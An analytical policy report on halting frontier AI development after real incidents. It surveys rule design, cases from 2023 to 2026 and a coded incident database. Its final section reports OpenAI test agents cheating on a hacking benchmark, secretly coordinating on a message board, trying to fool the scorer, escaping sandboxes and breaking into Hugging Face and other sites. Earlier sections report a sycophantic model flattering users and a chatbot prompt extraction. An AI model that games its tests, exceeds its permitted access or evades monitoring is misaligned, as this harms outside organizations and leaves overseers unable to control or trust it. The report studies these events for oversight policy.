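# Real-World AI Incidents as Triggers for Halting Frontier Development

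## What an incident-triggered halt is

An incident-triggered halt is a stop to some or all development of the most capable AI systems that begins once AI has caused a defined kind of harm. It differs from an immediate moratorium, which would stop development now based on arguments and forecasts, and from ordinary product regulation, under which authorities deal with individual faulty products without stopping the whole industry. An incident-triggered halt appeals mainly to people who find today's case for a moratorium too speculative but would accept a stop once AI had done serious damage.

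An incident-triggered halt would stop frontier development, which is the training, testing and internal use of the most capable general AI models of the day. A handful of companies do most of this work, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

### The stages of a model's life

A halt can apply at several stages of a model's development, and its effect depends heavily on the stage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the usual order. Developers first collect and clean an enormous amount of text, images and other data. In pre-training, they feed this data to a neural network, a program whose behavior depends on a vast number of adjustable values called weights. An algorithm corrects the weights as the network makes mistakes. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. It produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but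 is not yet specialized for a particular task.

Post-training turns the base model into something useful. One method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and receives a score, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more common. The score may come from people who judge the answers or from an automatic check, such as whether code runs. Developers also use this stage to train agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps and act through software tools. An agent can run code or place an order rather than only describe how, as a plain chatbot would.

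A model with tools and a network connection can do harm during training, before any customer uses it. For this reason, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) counts reinforcement learning on the company's frontier models among its highest-risk work. It also announces that OpenAI had paused such training on its latest models for two weeks.

Between rounds of training, developers test the model. They run the riskier tests in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep the model away from outside systems. Once satisfied with the results, they often use the model inside the company. Outsiders know little about this stage. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article based on more than two dozen sources, reports that staff at both companies worry about models the public has never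 seen. A halt that covered only release would not stop a company from running such a model internally.

A company can release a model by keeping the weights on its own computers and selling access, in which case it can withdraw the model later. Or it can publish the weights for anyone to download, and then nobody can recall them. A halt after an open release can prevent the next model but cannot withdraw the copies people have already downloaded.

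### Incidents, near misses and warning shots

In a hypothetical case, a hospital chain uses an AI agent to order its drugs. One weekend the agent switches a painkiller to a cheaper, stronger concentration without telling anyone. Nurses give the usual volume, and twelve patients die of overdoses. This is an incident, meaning an event in which an AI system contributed to actual harm. If a pharmacist had noticed the new labels before any patient received the drug, the switch would have been a near miss, an event in which an AI system could have caused serious harm but did not.

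Suppose also that a month earlier the agent had replaced one brand of bandage with another without asking, and nobody minded. That substitution was a precursor, an earlier and smaller event in the same chain of causes. Precursors are much easier to recognize afterwards than at the time, because most unexplained orders lead to nothing.

The deaths came from autonomous misbehavior, meaning harmful action by an AI system that nobody instructed or intended. If an employee with a grudge had told the agent to order the stronger drug, the case would have been misuse, in which a person directs an AI system toward the harm. The harm to patients is the same in both cases, but the faults are different and the remedies may be too.

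People who write about AI risk also use the term "warning shot" for an event that is alarming enough to change what people will do about AI risk, but not itself irrecoverable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) similarly defines it by its effect, which is to make the world much more aware of the danger. A near miss that hurts nobody can therefore be a warning shot, while an incident that kills people may not be one if the public ignores it. Nobody can know on the day of an event how people will respond, so if a rule ordered a halt "after a warning shot", nobody could tell that day whether it applied. Drafters have to list conditions that an investigator can check, and an event that meets all of them is a qualifying incident.

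### The seven parts of a rule

Any rule of this type has to settle seven matters. Suppose the country with the hospitals has already adopted the following one.

| Part | What it settles | The invented rule |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of event | Which sorts of harm count | Deaths that follow from an action nobody instructed an AI system to take |
| Severity threshold | The least harm that qualifies | Ten deaths |
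| Standard of attribution | How firmly the evidence must tie the harm to a model | More likely than not, the victims would have lived but for the model's action |
| Who reports | Who must tell the authorities, and how soon | The developer and the organization using the model, within three days of learning of the harm |
| Who decides | Who declares that the event qualifies | A national safety board, within 30 days of a report |
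| Scope of the halt | What stops, and for whom | Training and internal use of all models at least as capable, at every developer in the country |
| Condition for resuming | What ends the halt | The board accepts that the developer has found the cause and that its fix holds up in tests |

Twelve deaths meet the threshold, though nine would not have, however alarming the agent's conduct. The main dispute is over attribution, which means showing that a particular model caused or contributed to the harm. The developer blames the hospital, because the nurses skipped a required check of the concentration on each label. The board has to judge whether the patients would have lived if the agent had left the order alone. To do that, it needs the hospital's medical records and the developer's logs of the agent's actions. If the hospital never suspects the agent, it will record the deaths as a nursing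 error and the board will not hear of them.

Suppose the board does hear of the event and finds on the thirtieth day that it qualifies. Every developer in the country must now stop training models as capable as this one, including competitors that have never dealt with a hospital. They may resume once one company has found and fixed the fault in its own model. Each part of the rule looked reasonable alone, but they fit together poorly because the halt covers an industry while the condition for resuming concerns one firm. Competitors will either wait for a rival's repairs or resume without anyone having checked their own models for the same weakness.

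Reporting deserves more attention than its place in the middle of the table suggests. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sets out eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response and tests them on ten cases, varying the details to see when the verdict changes. The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events in which the AI's role was easy to identify. In other cases, the problem was often missing definitions or data rather than the criteria themselves. A threshold is useless if it depends on information that nobody has, as when a developer sees its model help someone with a weapon but has no way of learning whether that person later hurt anyone. The framework is meant for raising an alarm, not for stopping research, but a halt would depend on the same information, which would have to withstand much more hostile scrutiny.

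Existing law supplies few of the seven parts. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) argues that people who talk of a "kill switch" for AI mistake a legal problem for an engineering one. In Perez's view, the rules for any power to stop a system must define what can be stopped, who may stop it, what evidence is enough, and whose knowledge counts. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam and found that only seven had binding requirements about stopping. None fully specified when operation may resume.

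American proposals from 2026 have similar gaps. A House bill from July 2026, described in Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026), would let the Department of Homeland Security respond to a loss of control over a model by ordering the company to shut it down or limit it. Companies that refused would face penalties of up to $20 million a day. But the bill leaves a federal cybersecurity agency to decide later which companies, models and incidents it covers.

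In November, California's governor recommended a power to order shutdowns in an "emergency", and three members of Congress outlined a power to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a commentary for corporate risk officers, objects that both phrases rely on judgment rather than measurement. Neither proposal was law at the time. Both target dangerous models, as does the House bill, so even a well-drafted version would be narrower than a halt to all frontier development.

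### Test results as the trigger

Some older proposals would stop development when a model fails a test. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes a scheme in five steps. Developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at finding software flaws or designing biological weapons. When a model fails, its developer stops training it, pauses the development and deployment of similar models, restricts access to similar models already in use, and holds back related research papers. Other developers learn of the result and pause their own similar work. The failed model's developer then contains it, investigates why it failed, and adds safeguards. Work resumes only when certain safety thresholds are met.

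An incident-triggered halt is a response to something a model has already done, unlike coordinated pausing, which is triggered by what a model could do and can take effect before anyone outside the laboratory is at risk.

Alaga and Schuett did not say how bad a test result must be to trigger a pause. They wanted a high bar because a pause is so intrusive, but they also wanted to avoid passing a dangerous model. Parts of the idea have since entered company policy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Meta's commitment to stop developing a model that reaches its "critical" risk threshold if the company cannot reduce the risk. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* would instead regulate when developers may build systems above a specified capability level, also without waiting for harm.

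However, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests, so tests can miss a dangerous capability. Real harm provides evidence that does not depend on the quality of a test.

### Hard to dismiss, and possibly too late

Harm that has occurred is also harder to dispute. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, after a report that researchers had found a way around the safeguards on one of them. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Perez recounts that Anthropic contested the order, arguing that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models could do as much, and that nobody had shown any harm. The models were back worldwide by July 1, after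 Anthropic trained a filter against the bypass. A halt to all frontier training would cost far more than this order, which only restricted access to finished models, and would meet stronger resistance. One of the first objections would be that nobody had been hurt. Opponents could not say that after twelve patients had died, though they would still have plenty of other objections.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. Waiting for an incident before halting development means accepting that exposure to get the evidence. This may be reasonable if harms grow gradually, with a dozen deaths some years before a million, but it is a terrible choice if the first unmistakable harm leaves no chance to respond. Barnett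 and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and favor a global halt, point out that an emergency can spur a halt only if humanity survives it.

Even a survivable disaster may fail to qualify if investigators cannot connect it to a model. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, an essay on the forum LessWrong that argues against waiting, gives the example of a pandemic started with AI help. Scientists still dispute where COVID-19 came from. A pathogen designed with a model's help might carry no sign of it, and the incriminating conversations might be scattered across several accounts or no longer exist. Although the essay argues for one side, the difficulty it describes is real and affects exactly the type of catastrophe that a severity threshold is meant to catch.

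Drafters can make the halt come sooner by lowering the threshold or accepting weaker proof. If the hypothetical rule required one death instead of ten, the board could open its inquiry after the first fatal overdose. But it would then be asking a whole industry to stop over one death that the developer could plausibly blame on a tired nurse's mistake.

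## Incidents since 2023 that did not pause frontier development

Between February 2023 and June 2026, AI products exposed private conversations, threatened users, encouraged delusions and produced sexualized images of real people. In response, companies and governments stopped some features and updates, and occasionally a whole product in one country. No developer announced that it was suspending frontier training because of any of these events.

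| Date and event | Harm | What stopped | For how long | Did frontier training stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2023: Microsoft's Bing chatbot turns on users | Insults and threats | A feature (long conversations) | Microsoft began loosening the limit within about a week | No; GPT-4 came out on March 14 |
| Mar 2023: ChatGPT data breach | Exposed conversations and payment details | A product, in Italy | March 31 to April 28 | No; the order covered Italian users' data |
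| Oct 2023: Cruise robotaxi drags a pedestrian | Serious injury | Driverless service in California | No fixed end date | No; the order covered robotaxis |
| Dec 2023: Tesla recall over Autosteer | Crashes involving the feature | Nothing; Tesla sent a software update | – | No |
| Apr 2025: sycophantic GPT-4o update | Encouragement of delusions and harmful plans | One update | For good | No |
| May 2025: Grok's "white genocide" posts | Political propaganda in unrelated answers | Nothing, by Perez's coding | – | No |
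| Jul 2025: Grok praises Hitler | Antisemitic abuse | A feature (text replies on X) | A few days | No; Grok 4 came out on July 9 |
| Sep 2025: hackers use Claude for espionage | Break-ins at several organizations | The hackers' accounts | For good | No |
| Jan 2026: Grok's sexualized images | Abuse of real women and children | A feature; the product in Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines | From several days to about three weeks in those countries | No |
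| Jun 2026: bypass of safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 | None shown | Two products, worldwide | June 12 to July 1 | No; the order covered access |

The two car cases concern driving software, but they show how much official responses can differ. Perez recounts that California suspended Cruise's permits, whereas the federal recall of about two million Teslas was a software update that left every car on the road.

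Unlike the other cases, the June 2026 order made two frontier models unavailable to everyone. No government had done this after an actual harm, and the order was based on a demonstrated weakness rather than an incident. OpenAI also delayed the release of GPT-5.6 that month, at the government's request and under protest, and no incident had occurred in that case either.

### Bing, February 2023

In early February 2023, Microsoft gave a small group of users access to a new chatbot in its Bing search engine. According to Time's *Bing's AI Is Threatening Users. That's No Laughing Matter* (2023), Marvin von Hagen, a student from Germany, soon got it to reveal its internal codename, Sydney, and what appeared to be rules set by its programmers. On February 16, the New York Times published a conversation between the chatbot and the journalist Kevin Roose. *How to Understand Large Language Models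 through Improv* (McGregor, 2023) summarizes it as the chatbot trying to end Roose's marriage.

In *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week, Microsoft acknowledged replies in "a style we didn't intend" and said that most people would not run into them. On February 17 it capped conversations at 5 exchanges and each user at 50 exchanges a day, explaining that very long sessions could confuse the underlying model. Microsoft first raised the limits the following week, after a backlash from users who wanted longer chats back, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*. By March 25 the limits stood at 20 exchanges per conversation and 200 per day, according to Pureinfotech's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (2023).

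Meanwhile, the model behind the chatbot became the most advanced on the market. OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, and Microsoft confirmed the same day that Bing had been running on a version of it for five weeks (Virtualization Review, *GPT-4, Powering New Bing, 'Surpasses ChatGPT in Its Advanced Reasoning Capabilities'*, 2023). Two days later, Morris (2023) reported in *Microsoft opens its Bing chatbot to basically everyone* that the waiting list had all but disappeared, so more people had access to the chatbot a month after the scandal than before it.

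OpenAI said it had spent six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it, so the model existed well before Sydney made the news. Halting new training in February would have delayed GPT-4's successors, but only a halt on releases would have affected GPT-4 itself.

Mollman (2023), in *'You are irrelevant and doomed'*, reports that Sydney had already unsettled users months before the new Bing appeared, but the launch still went ahead.

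### Italy's block on ChatGPT, spring 2023

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, went further than Microsoft had. On March 20, 2023, a breach at ChatGPT exposed users' conversations and subscribers' payment information. AGI's *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023) reports that on March 31 the authority announced an immediate, provisional limit on OpenAI's processing of Italian users' data and opened an investigation. The Garante's president had issued the order the day before under an urgent procedure, and the full board ratified it on April 8.

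The order was based on the European Union's general privacy law, which lets a national authority restrict the processing of personal data. OpenAI itself blocked access for users in Italy in response, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

On April 12, Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023) set out what OpenAI had to do by April 30 to get the limit lifted. The company had to publish a clear notice about its use of personal data, ask users to confirm their age, and let people correct or erase false information about themselves. It also had to let people who had never used ChatGPT object to the use of their data. Some requirements had later deadlines, including September 30 for a working age-verification system. ChatGPT returned on April 28, and the authority was satisfied for the time being.

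Italy's 2023 order against ChatGPT was better designed than most of what lawmakers have proposed since, because someone had the power to issue it and the company knew what would end it and by when. But it covered one product in one country, and its conditions had nothing to do with how capable or dangerous the model was. One condition barred OpenAI from citing its contract with users as the legal ground for training on their data, but OpenAI could continue training if it relied on consent or "legitimate interest" instead. The authority said it did not want to hamper AI's development, as Fortune (2023) reported.

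In November 2024, Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports that a Rome court suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it on March 18, 2026. According to PPC Land, the court ruled only on a point of jurisdiction and never examined whether OpenAI had broken the law. The authority's earlier provisional order had achieved its purpose in four weeks, before any court could rule on it, while the fine took much longer and was overturned. This is discouraging for anyone who wants national regulators to order halts, because a halt to frontier training would cost a developer far more than €15 million, and the developer would presumably start by challenging jurisdiction too.

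### The GPT-4o update, April 2025

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it much more sycophantic, meaning more likely to flatter users and agree with them whether or not they were right. VentureBeat (2025) reported that the updated model supported delusions and destructive ideas. At the time, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

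OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the problem partly to a reward, added during reinforcement learning, that was based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the new reward and other changes together weakened the main reward that had been limiting sycophancy. No test before launch measured sycophancy specifically. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but users in a small trial liked it, and OpenAI chose to launch.

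By Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later promised to treat such behavior as a reason to block a launch.

This is the company's own account, but its most embarrassing admission, that it overrode its testers' doubts, is easy to believe. The case is hard for a halt rule to handle because nobody counted the people the update harmed, and the dangerous version was gone five days after the rollout began. Yet the fault came from the training method, and every developer that rewards a model for pleasing people runs a similar risk. Investigators with the power to delay further training could have checked whether the next models had the same weakness, but restoring the old version solved the immediate problem and removed the pressure to check.

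### Grok, 2025 and 2026

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, answers people publicly on the social network X. In May 2025 it began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated answers. Perez classes this as one of only two cases in the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of AI harms, in which a system resisted being stopped, because Grok did not respond to the first attempts at correction. The other case is a Cruise taxi that pulled away from a police officer. Perez's classification of Grok seems too broad, since xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the chatbot's instructions, which would make the episode more a case of human interference than of resistance by the system.

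On July 8, 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI deleted posts and temporarily stopped the chatbot from replying in text on X. The next day, it presented Grok 4, its new frontier model. The timing is strong evidence that a public scandal over a model's behavior need not delay its successor.

In January 2026, people were using Grok to turn photographs of real women and children into sexualized images. X first restricted the image tool to paying subscribers, then announced a block on such edits of real people. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines cut off access to Grok until the company gave them assurances. Italy's data protection authority took the milder step of formally warning users of tools such as Grok, ChatGPT and Clothoff about deepfakes, which are realistic fabricated images or recordings of a person (Garante Privacy, 2026). None of these measures concerned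 the training of xAI's next model.

### Perez's count of 1,213 incidents

Ten selected cases could give a misleading picture, and Perez's study is the best check on them. Perez used the AI Incident Database as of May 2026, which held 1,480 incidents going back to 2003. After setting aside 80 to develop the method, Perez had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the remaining 1,400. For each incident, the models recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system if anything did, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez then excluded the cases in which AI was incidental, leaving 1,213.

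In 972 of these, or about 80%, there was no stop. The other 241 break down as follows.

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A decision by the company or another private institution | 76 |
| An order from a government agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A cutoff by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| A technical cutoff inside the system | 32 |

Institutions thus account for 209 of the 241 stops, or 87%. The built-in "kill switch" of popular imagination comes last.

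The two models agreed on 91% of incidents about whether AI was central, 80% about what stopped the system and 60% about whether a stop was feasible. The last figure is poor, and some of the agreement would have arisen by chance because most incidents fall into one category. Perez also rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which both models agreed and changed the coding of five. These problems affect the headline figure less than might be expected. Settling the contested cases the other way raises the no-stop share to about 86%, and the share is 82.6% among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically throughout.

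A bigger difficulty is deciding what counts as a stop. Perez's rules exclude withdrawing a system after a completed harm. In 2016, a security robot in a Californian mall knocked down a small child and resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, which Perez codes as no stop. But Perez does count Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests after a car killed a pedestrian in 2018, so the distinction is hard to follow.

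A halt triggered by an incident would nearly always begin after the harm was complete. The 80% figure therefore reflects how rarely anyone interrupts a harmful deployment, not the share of incidents that had no consequences. Perez also did not look for pauses in the training of later models.

The database is skewed because it includes only publicly reported incidents. Deepfakes and scandals make the news, but a failure inside a company may not, and a harm that someone quietly prevented is even less likely to appear. The median incident dates from 2024. Only 120 of the 1,213 incidents involve agents or other highly autonomous systems, such as self-driving cars. Stops were more common among those, at 32% compared with 18% for ordinary tools, though Perez warns that the models were least reliable at judging autonomy.

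### Why no pause followed

The harms may have been too small to prompt a pause. That is plausible for Bing and for Grok's posts, which offended and frightened people but did not obviously injure them. It is less convincing for the images of January 2026, which had many identifiable victims. Families have also linked suicides to chatbots, but those deaths happened one at a time. The 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, killed about 120 children according to Newsweek, but AI's role in it is still disputed. The size of a harm matters, but people may still not see a large harm as a single event that AI caused.

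Missing legal authority partly explains the lack of stops. Of the 972 incidents without a stop, Perez judged that a stop was possible but absent in 632, and that in 506 of those the missing element was legal or institutional. Perez's coding rules inflate the 506 figure by treating deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms as a legal gap by default. For physical harms, the missing element was usually the technology to stop the system.

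The individual cases also suggest that a lack of authority only partly explains why development continued. Italy's regulator found a usable power within days of the breach, and the US government found one three days after Fable 5's release. Both used their powers to restrict access to a product rather than to pause development. A developer also needs nobody's permission to stop its own training. In 340 of Perez's incidents, somebody could have stopped the system but did not, although the two models' classifications differed most on whether anyone had the power to stop it.

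Competition is the usual explanation for why development continued, but these cases do little to test it. Microsoft was trying to get ahead of Google in search when it widened access to Bing, and xAI was trying to catch up with rivals when it presented Grok 4 a day after the Hitler posts. Both decisions are consistent with fear of falling behind, but also with a belief that the problem was minor and already fixed. Distinguishing between these explanations would require internal records showing that someone proposed a pause and was overruled because of a competitor's schedule.

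There is some evidence that people got used to misbehaving chatbots. In 2016 Microsoft took an earlier chatbot, Tay, offline within a day of its first racist posts, but seven years later it responded to Sydney's threats by limiting the length of conversations. This was perhaps partly because Bing mattered far more to Microsoft's business, and because threats are easy to dismiss when a program has no means of carrying them out. Concern did not simply fade in Grok's case, either. The May 2025 posts led to no stop at all by Perez's coding, whereas the images of 2026 led several governments to block it. People may become used to one kind of misconduct and still react to a new one.

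The best-supported explanation is that a remedy far cheaper than a training pause was nearly always available. Microsoft shortened conversations, OpenAI restored the previous version of its model, Tesla sent out new software and Anthropic trained a filter. Each remedy addressed the complaint people were making, so even a regulator with full powers might have struggled to justify more. But such remedies depend on the harm coming through a product that the company can change or withdraw. They would be of little use if a model caused harm during training or testing, before release.

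## The OpenAI agent incidents of 2026 and the training pauses that followed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. No one had instructed the agents to do this. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so the company could not resolve the problem by withdrawing a product or restoring an earlier version. Within about two weeks of discovering the attack, OpenAI had paused part of its frontier training.

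The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. In each task, an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of characters as proof. OpenAI runs such tests in sandboxes and switches off some of its usual safeguards to measure a model's full capabilities.

### From May 8 to July 21

OpenAI's technical report on the incident traces the trouble to May 8, during training rather than testing. An agent was working on a spreadsheet task that depended on files on the internet, which it had no permission to access. It tried to get past its restrictions and failed. On May 12, another agent that lacked a file left a note for other agents on an internal service that many of them shared, although OpenAI had meant them to work in isolation. By May 13, more agents had found such notes and were adding their own.

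By May 26, agents had reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed this around the time it happened and also saw an agent using the message board. But the leaders who dealt with the consequences in July did not know about the board or understand its importance.

On June 26, agents in an ExploitGym run took control of the shared service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and the responders traced the activity to the test and to the message board. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run "was not required". The alert was perhaps easy to explain away because the test was supposed to produce hacking.

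The agents continued until their traffic knocked out the service late on July 4. On July 5, responders discovered how much control the agents had gained, and OpenAI took the service offline. It closed the routes it knew about, told the software's developer about the flaw, and resumed its hacking tests on July 7. The repair had wiped the message board as a side effect. By July 8 the agents had built a new one and were back on the internet.

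OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13, running code on 41 of its servers and downloading four private code repositories. Over the following days, agents went further into OpenAI's research systems.

OpenAI did not know about the break-in while it was happening. Hugging Face found the intrusion and announced it on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. An alert on July 19 about OpenAI's internal systems set off a separate investigation. On July 20 the two companies compared evidence and realized they were probably investigating the same attack. OpenAI disclosed its part on July 21.

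A rule that halted development only after harm to an outsider could not have applied before July 11, two months after the first attempt to get past a restriction, and OpenAI would have had nothing to report until July 20. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". It also estimates that the company's current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI had monitors of this kind in May but did not run them on these tests. It has since tuned them to detect this behavior, so the estimate probably overstates how well they work.

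### Why about 700 agents joined the attack

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' behavior: two from METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They worked from more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and written reasoning. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents were on the board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

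The attack grew out of an attempt to cheat. Some ExploitGym tasks have no known solution, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had found a way to produce correct answers without doing the tasks. But their written reasoning shows that they expected the automatic scorer to check how they got their answers and fail them for cheating. Hundreds of agents then worked on ways to fool the scorer. METR found that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

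OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the break-in did not raise the agents' scores. Some agents refused to take part, writing that the attack was unethical.

OpenAI also found that elaborate cheating and unauthorized communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that the training had rewarded some of the cheating. This matters for deciding what to halt because, although shutting down the test ended the attack, later models trained in the same way might learn the same behavior, as with the sycophantic GPT-4o update of 2025.

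The METR investigation was independent within limits. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment, though they used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to its models. OpenAI set the dates and the questions, and could remove non-public information from the text. METR says the removals it did not mark were unimportant to its conclusions. It also admits that its staff, while drafting, kept in mind the risk of discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders in. Because there was so much material, the researchers relied heavily on AI agents to read it, and they describe those agents as often unreliable.

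None of this casts much doubt on the broad finding that hundreds of agents cooperated in an attack. The bigger gap is in what OpenAI asked them to study, which excluded the events in training before late June, OpenAI's own investigation, and its plans for repair. They also did not assess the decisions of June 27 and July 7 to let the tests run. A halt rule would have taken those decisions away from the company, and the public has only OpenAI's account of them.

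### What OpenAI stopped in July and August

OpenAI began with emergency measures on July 20, blocking ExploitGym from running and stopping frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools connected to the internet. OpenAI says it restored a more limited way of running code fairly quickly, then reviewed the remaining work case by case.

By July 23, OpenAI had shut down the family of research models behind the attack and locked away their weights. On July 25 it stopped all training of the main model and its derivatives, and on July 29 it shut down one more version that it had missed.

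OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to strengthen its sandboxes, attack its own defenses and extend its monitoring. It delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the large run had restarted on August 28, under new safety and security requirements, and that some smaller experimental runs were still on hold.

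During these events, on August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, an upcoming model that had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its written policy on dangerous capabilities, a model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework required OpenAI to slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards.

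OpenAI imposed its strictest security rules on work with Astra, but on August 18 it had yet to move a significant number of Astra training runs and tests to safer systems. It confirmed the "critical" rating on September 1.

| What OpenAI stopped | When | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models in research clusters that could run code or use internet tools | From July 20; some work resumed soon after | The Hugging Face incident |
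| The research model behind the attack, and its derivatives | From July 23 to 25; weights still locked away in late August | The Hugging Face incident |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Two weeks from late July | Mainly the Hugging Face incident |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until August 28 | The incident and the Astra finding |
| Astra work that fell short of the new security rules | From August 7; much of it still paused on August 18 | The Astra finding |
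| Training and all other running of the most capable models | From late September to October 1 | The escape of September 20 |

OpenAI itself did not clearly separate the two causes. According to Fortune (2026), it told reporters on August 18 that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though the incident had shown how urgent they were. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, gave "various degrees of misalignment" in unreleased models as a further reason, meaning behavior that conflicted with their developers' intentions.

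The incident is the most likely trigger for the two-week pause. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) places the start of the pause in late July. If that date is right, the August 7 finding came too late to have caused it. In its September 1 account, OpenAI also says it paused after the incident to secure its training systems. Its remark to reporters was about the new safeguards, some of which it did add because of Astra.

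Test results triggered the restrictions specific to Astra, much as Alaga and Schuett had proposed in 2023. OpenAI had already committed to these restrictions in writing, so they would probably have followed even if the agents had never left their sandbox. The delay of the largest training run is harder to classify, because both the break-in and the test results gave grounds for it. OpenAI intended the run for future versions of Astra and held it back until the systems that would host it were more secure.

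OpenAI had already suspended internal use of a single model before the summer's measures, which Fortune described as the first time the company had paused aspects of AI development over safety. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on July 20, describes how the company let some staff use a model built for very long tasks, then suspended access after the model took unwanted actions that earlier tests had not caught. OpenAI built new tests from the failures and added monitoring before letting a limited group back in. The case is a modest example of the sequence that advocates of incident-triggered halts hope for, in which a developer stops, learns from the failure and resumes under tighter conditions.

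### More incidents, and a second pause

OpenAI reviewed its agents' past activity after July and kept finding more incidents, some of which outsiders reported first. On September 4, a group of researchers published evidence that OpenAI agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the site had previously received about 20 edits in a decade. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behavior. Nolan (2026) recounts that unnamed employees told Reuters they had known about the episode for weeks.

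By late September, OpenAI had acknowledged dozens of other unauthorized actions. Some affected government websites in the United States and Australia, and in others, agents leaked ChatGPT users' private images. OpenAI eventually notified more than 100 organizations.

On September 20, just over three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest training run, an agent working on an information-search task got out of its sandbox and sent queries to a public chatbot. All the activity disclosed before then dated from July 20 or earlier, before OpenAI tightened its security.

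OpenAI disclosed the escape on September 25 and blamed a gap in its controls. It paused the training of its most advanced models and stopped running its most capable ones. It said it would resume after confirming that the gap was closed and making further attempts to break its own defenses. The September 20 agent may not have been the only one loose that weekend. The research firm Transluce reported evidence that an OpenAI agent had tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on September 19 and 20. OpenAI had not responded when Kahn's article appeared.

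Nobody has shown that the queries to the chatbot hurt anyone, so on the known facts the escape was at most a near miss. It still led to a broader stop than the break-in at Hugging Face. In July, OpenAI had let frontier models keep running where they could neither execute code nor reach the internet. Under a rule that required actual harm, training could have continued in September. OpenAI presumably chose the broader stop because it had just spent two months on repairs that were supposed to prevent such an escape.

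The September pause ended on October 1, but OpenAI did not announce this until October 23. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes the evidence behind the decision to resume. OpenAI had assigned teams of AI agents to try to escape its restricted environments and had fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. It also decided to train its frontier models without internet access from then on.

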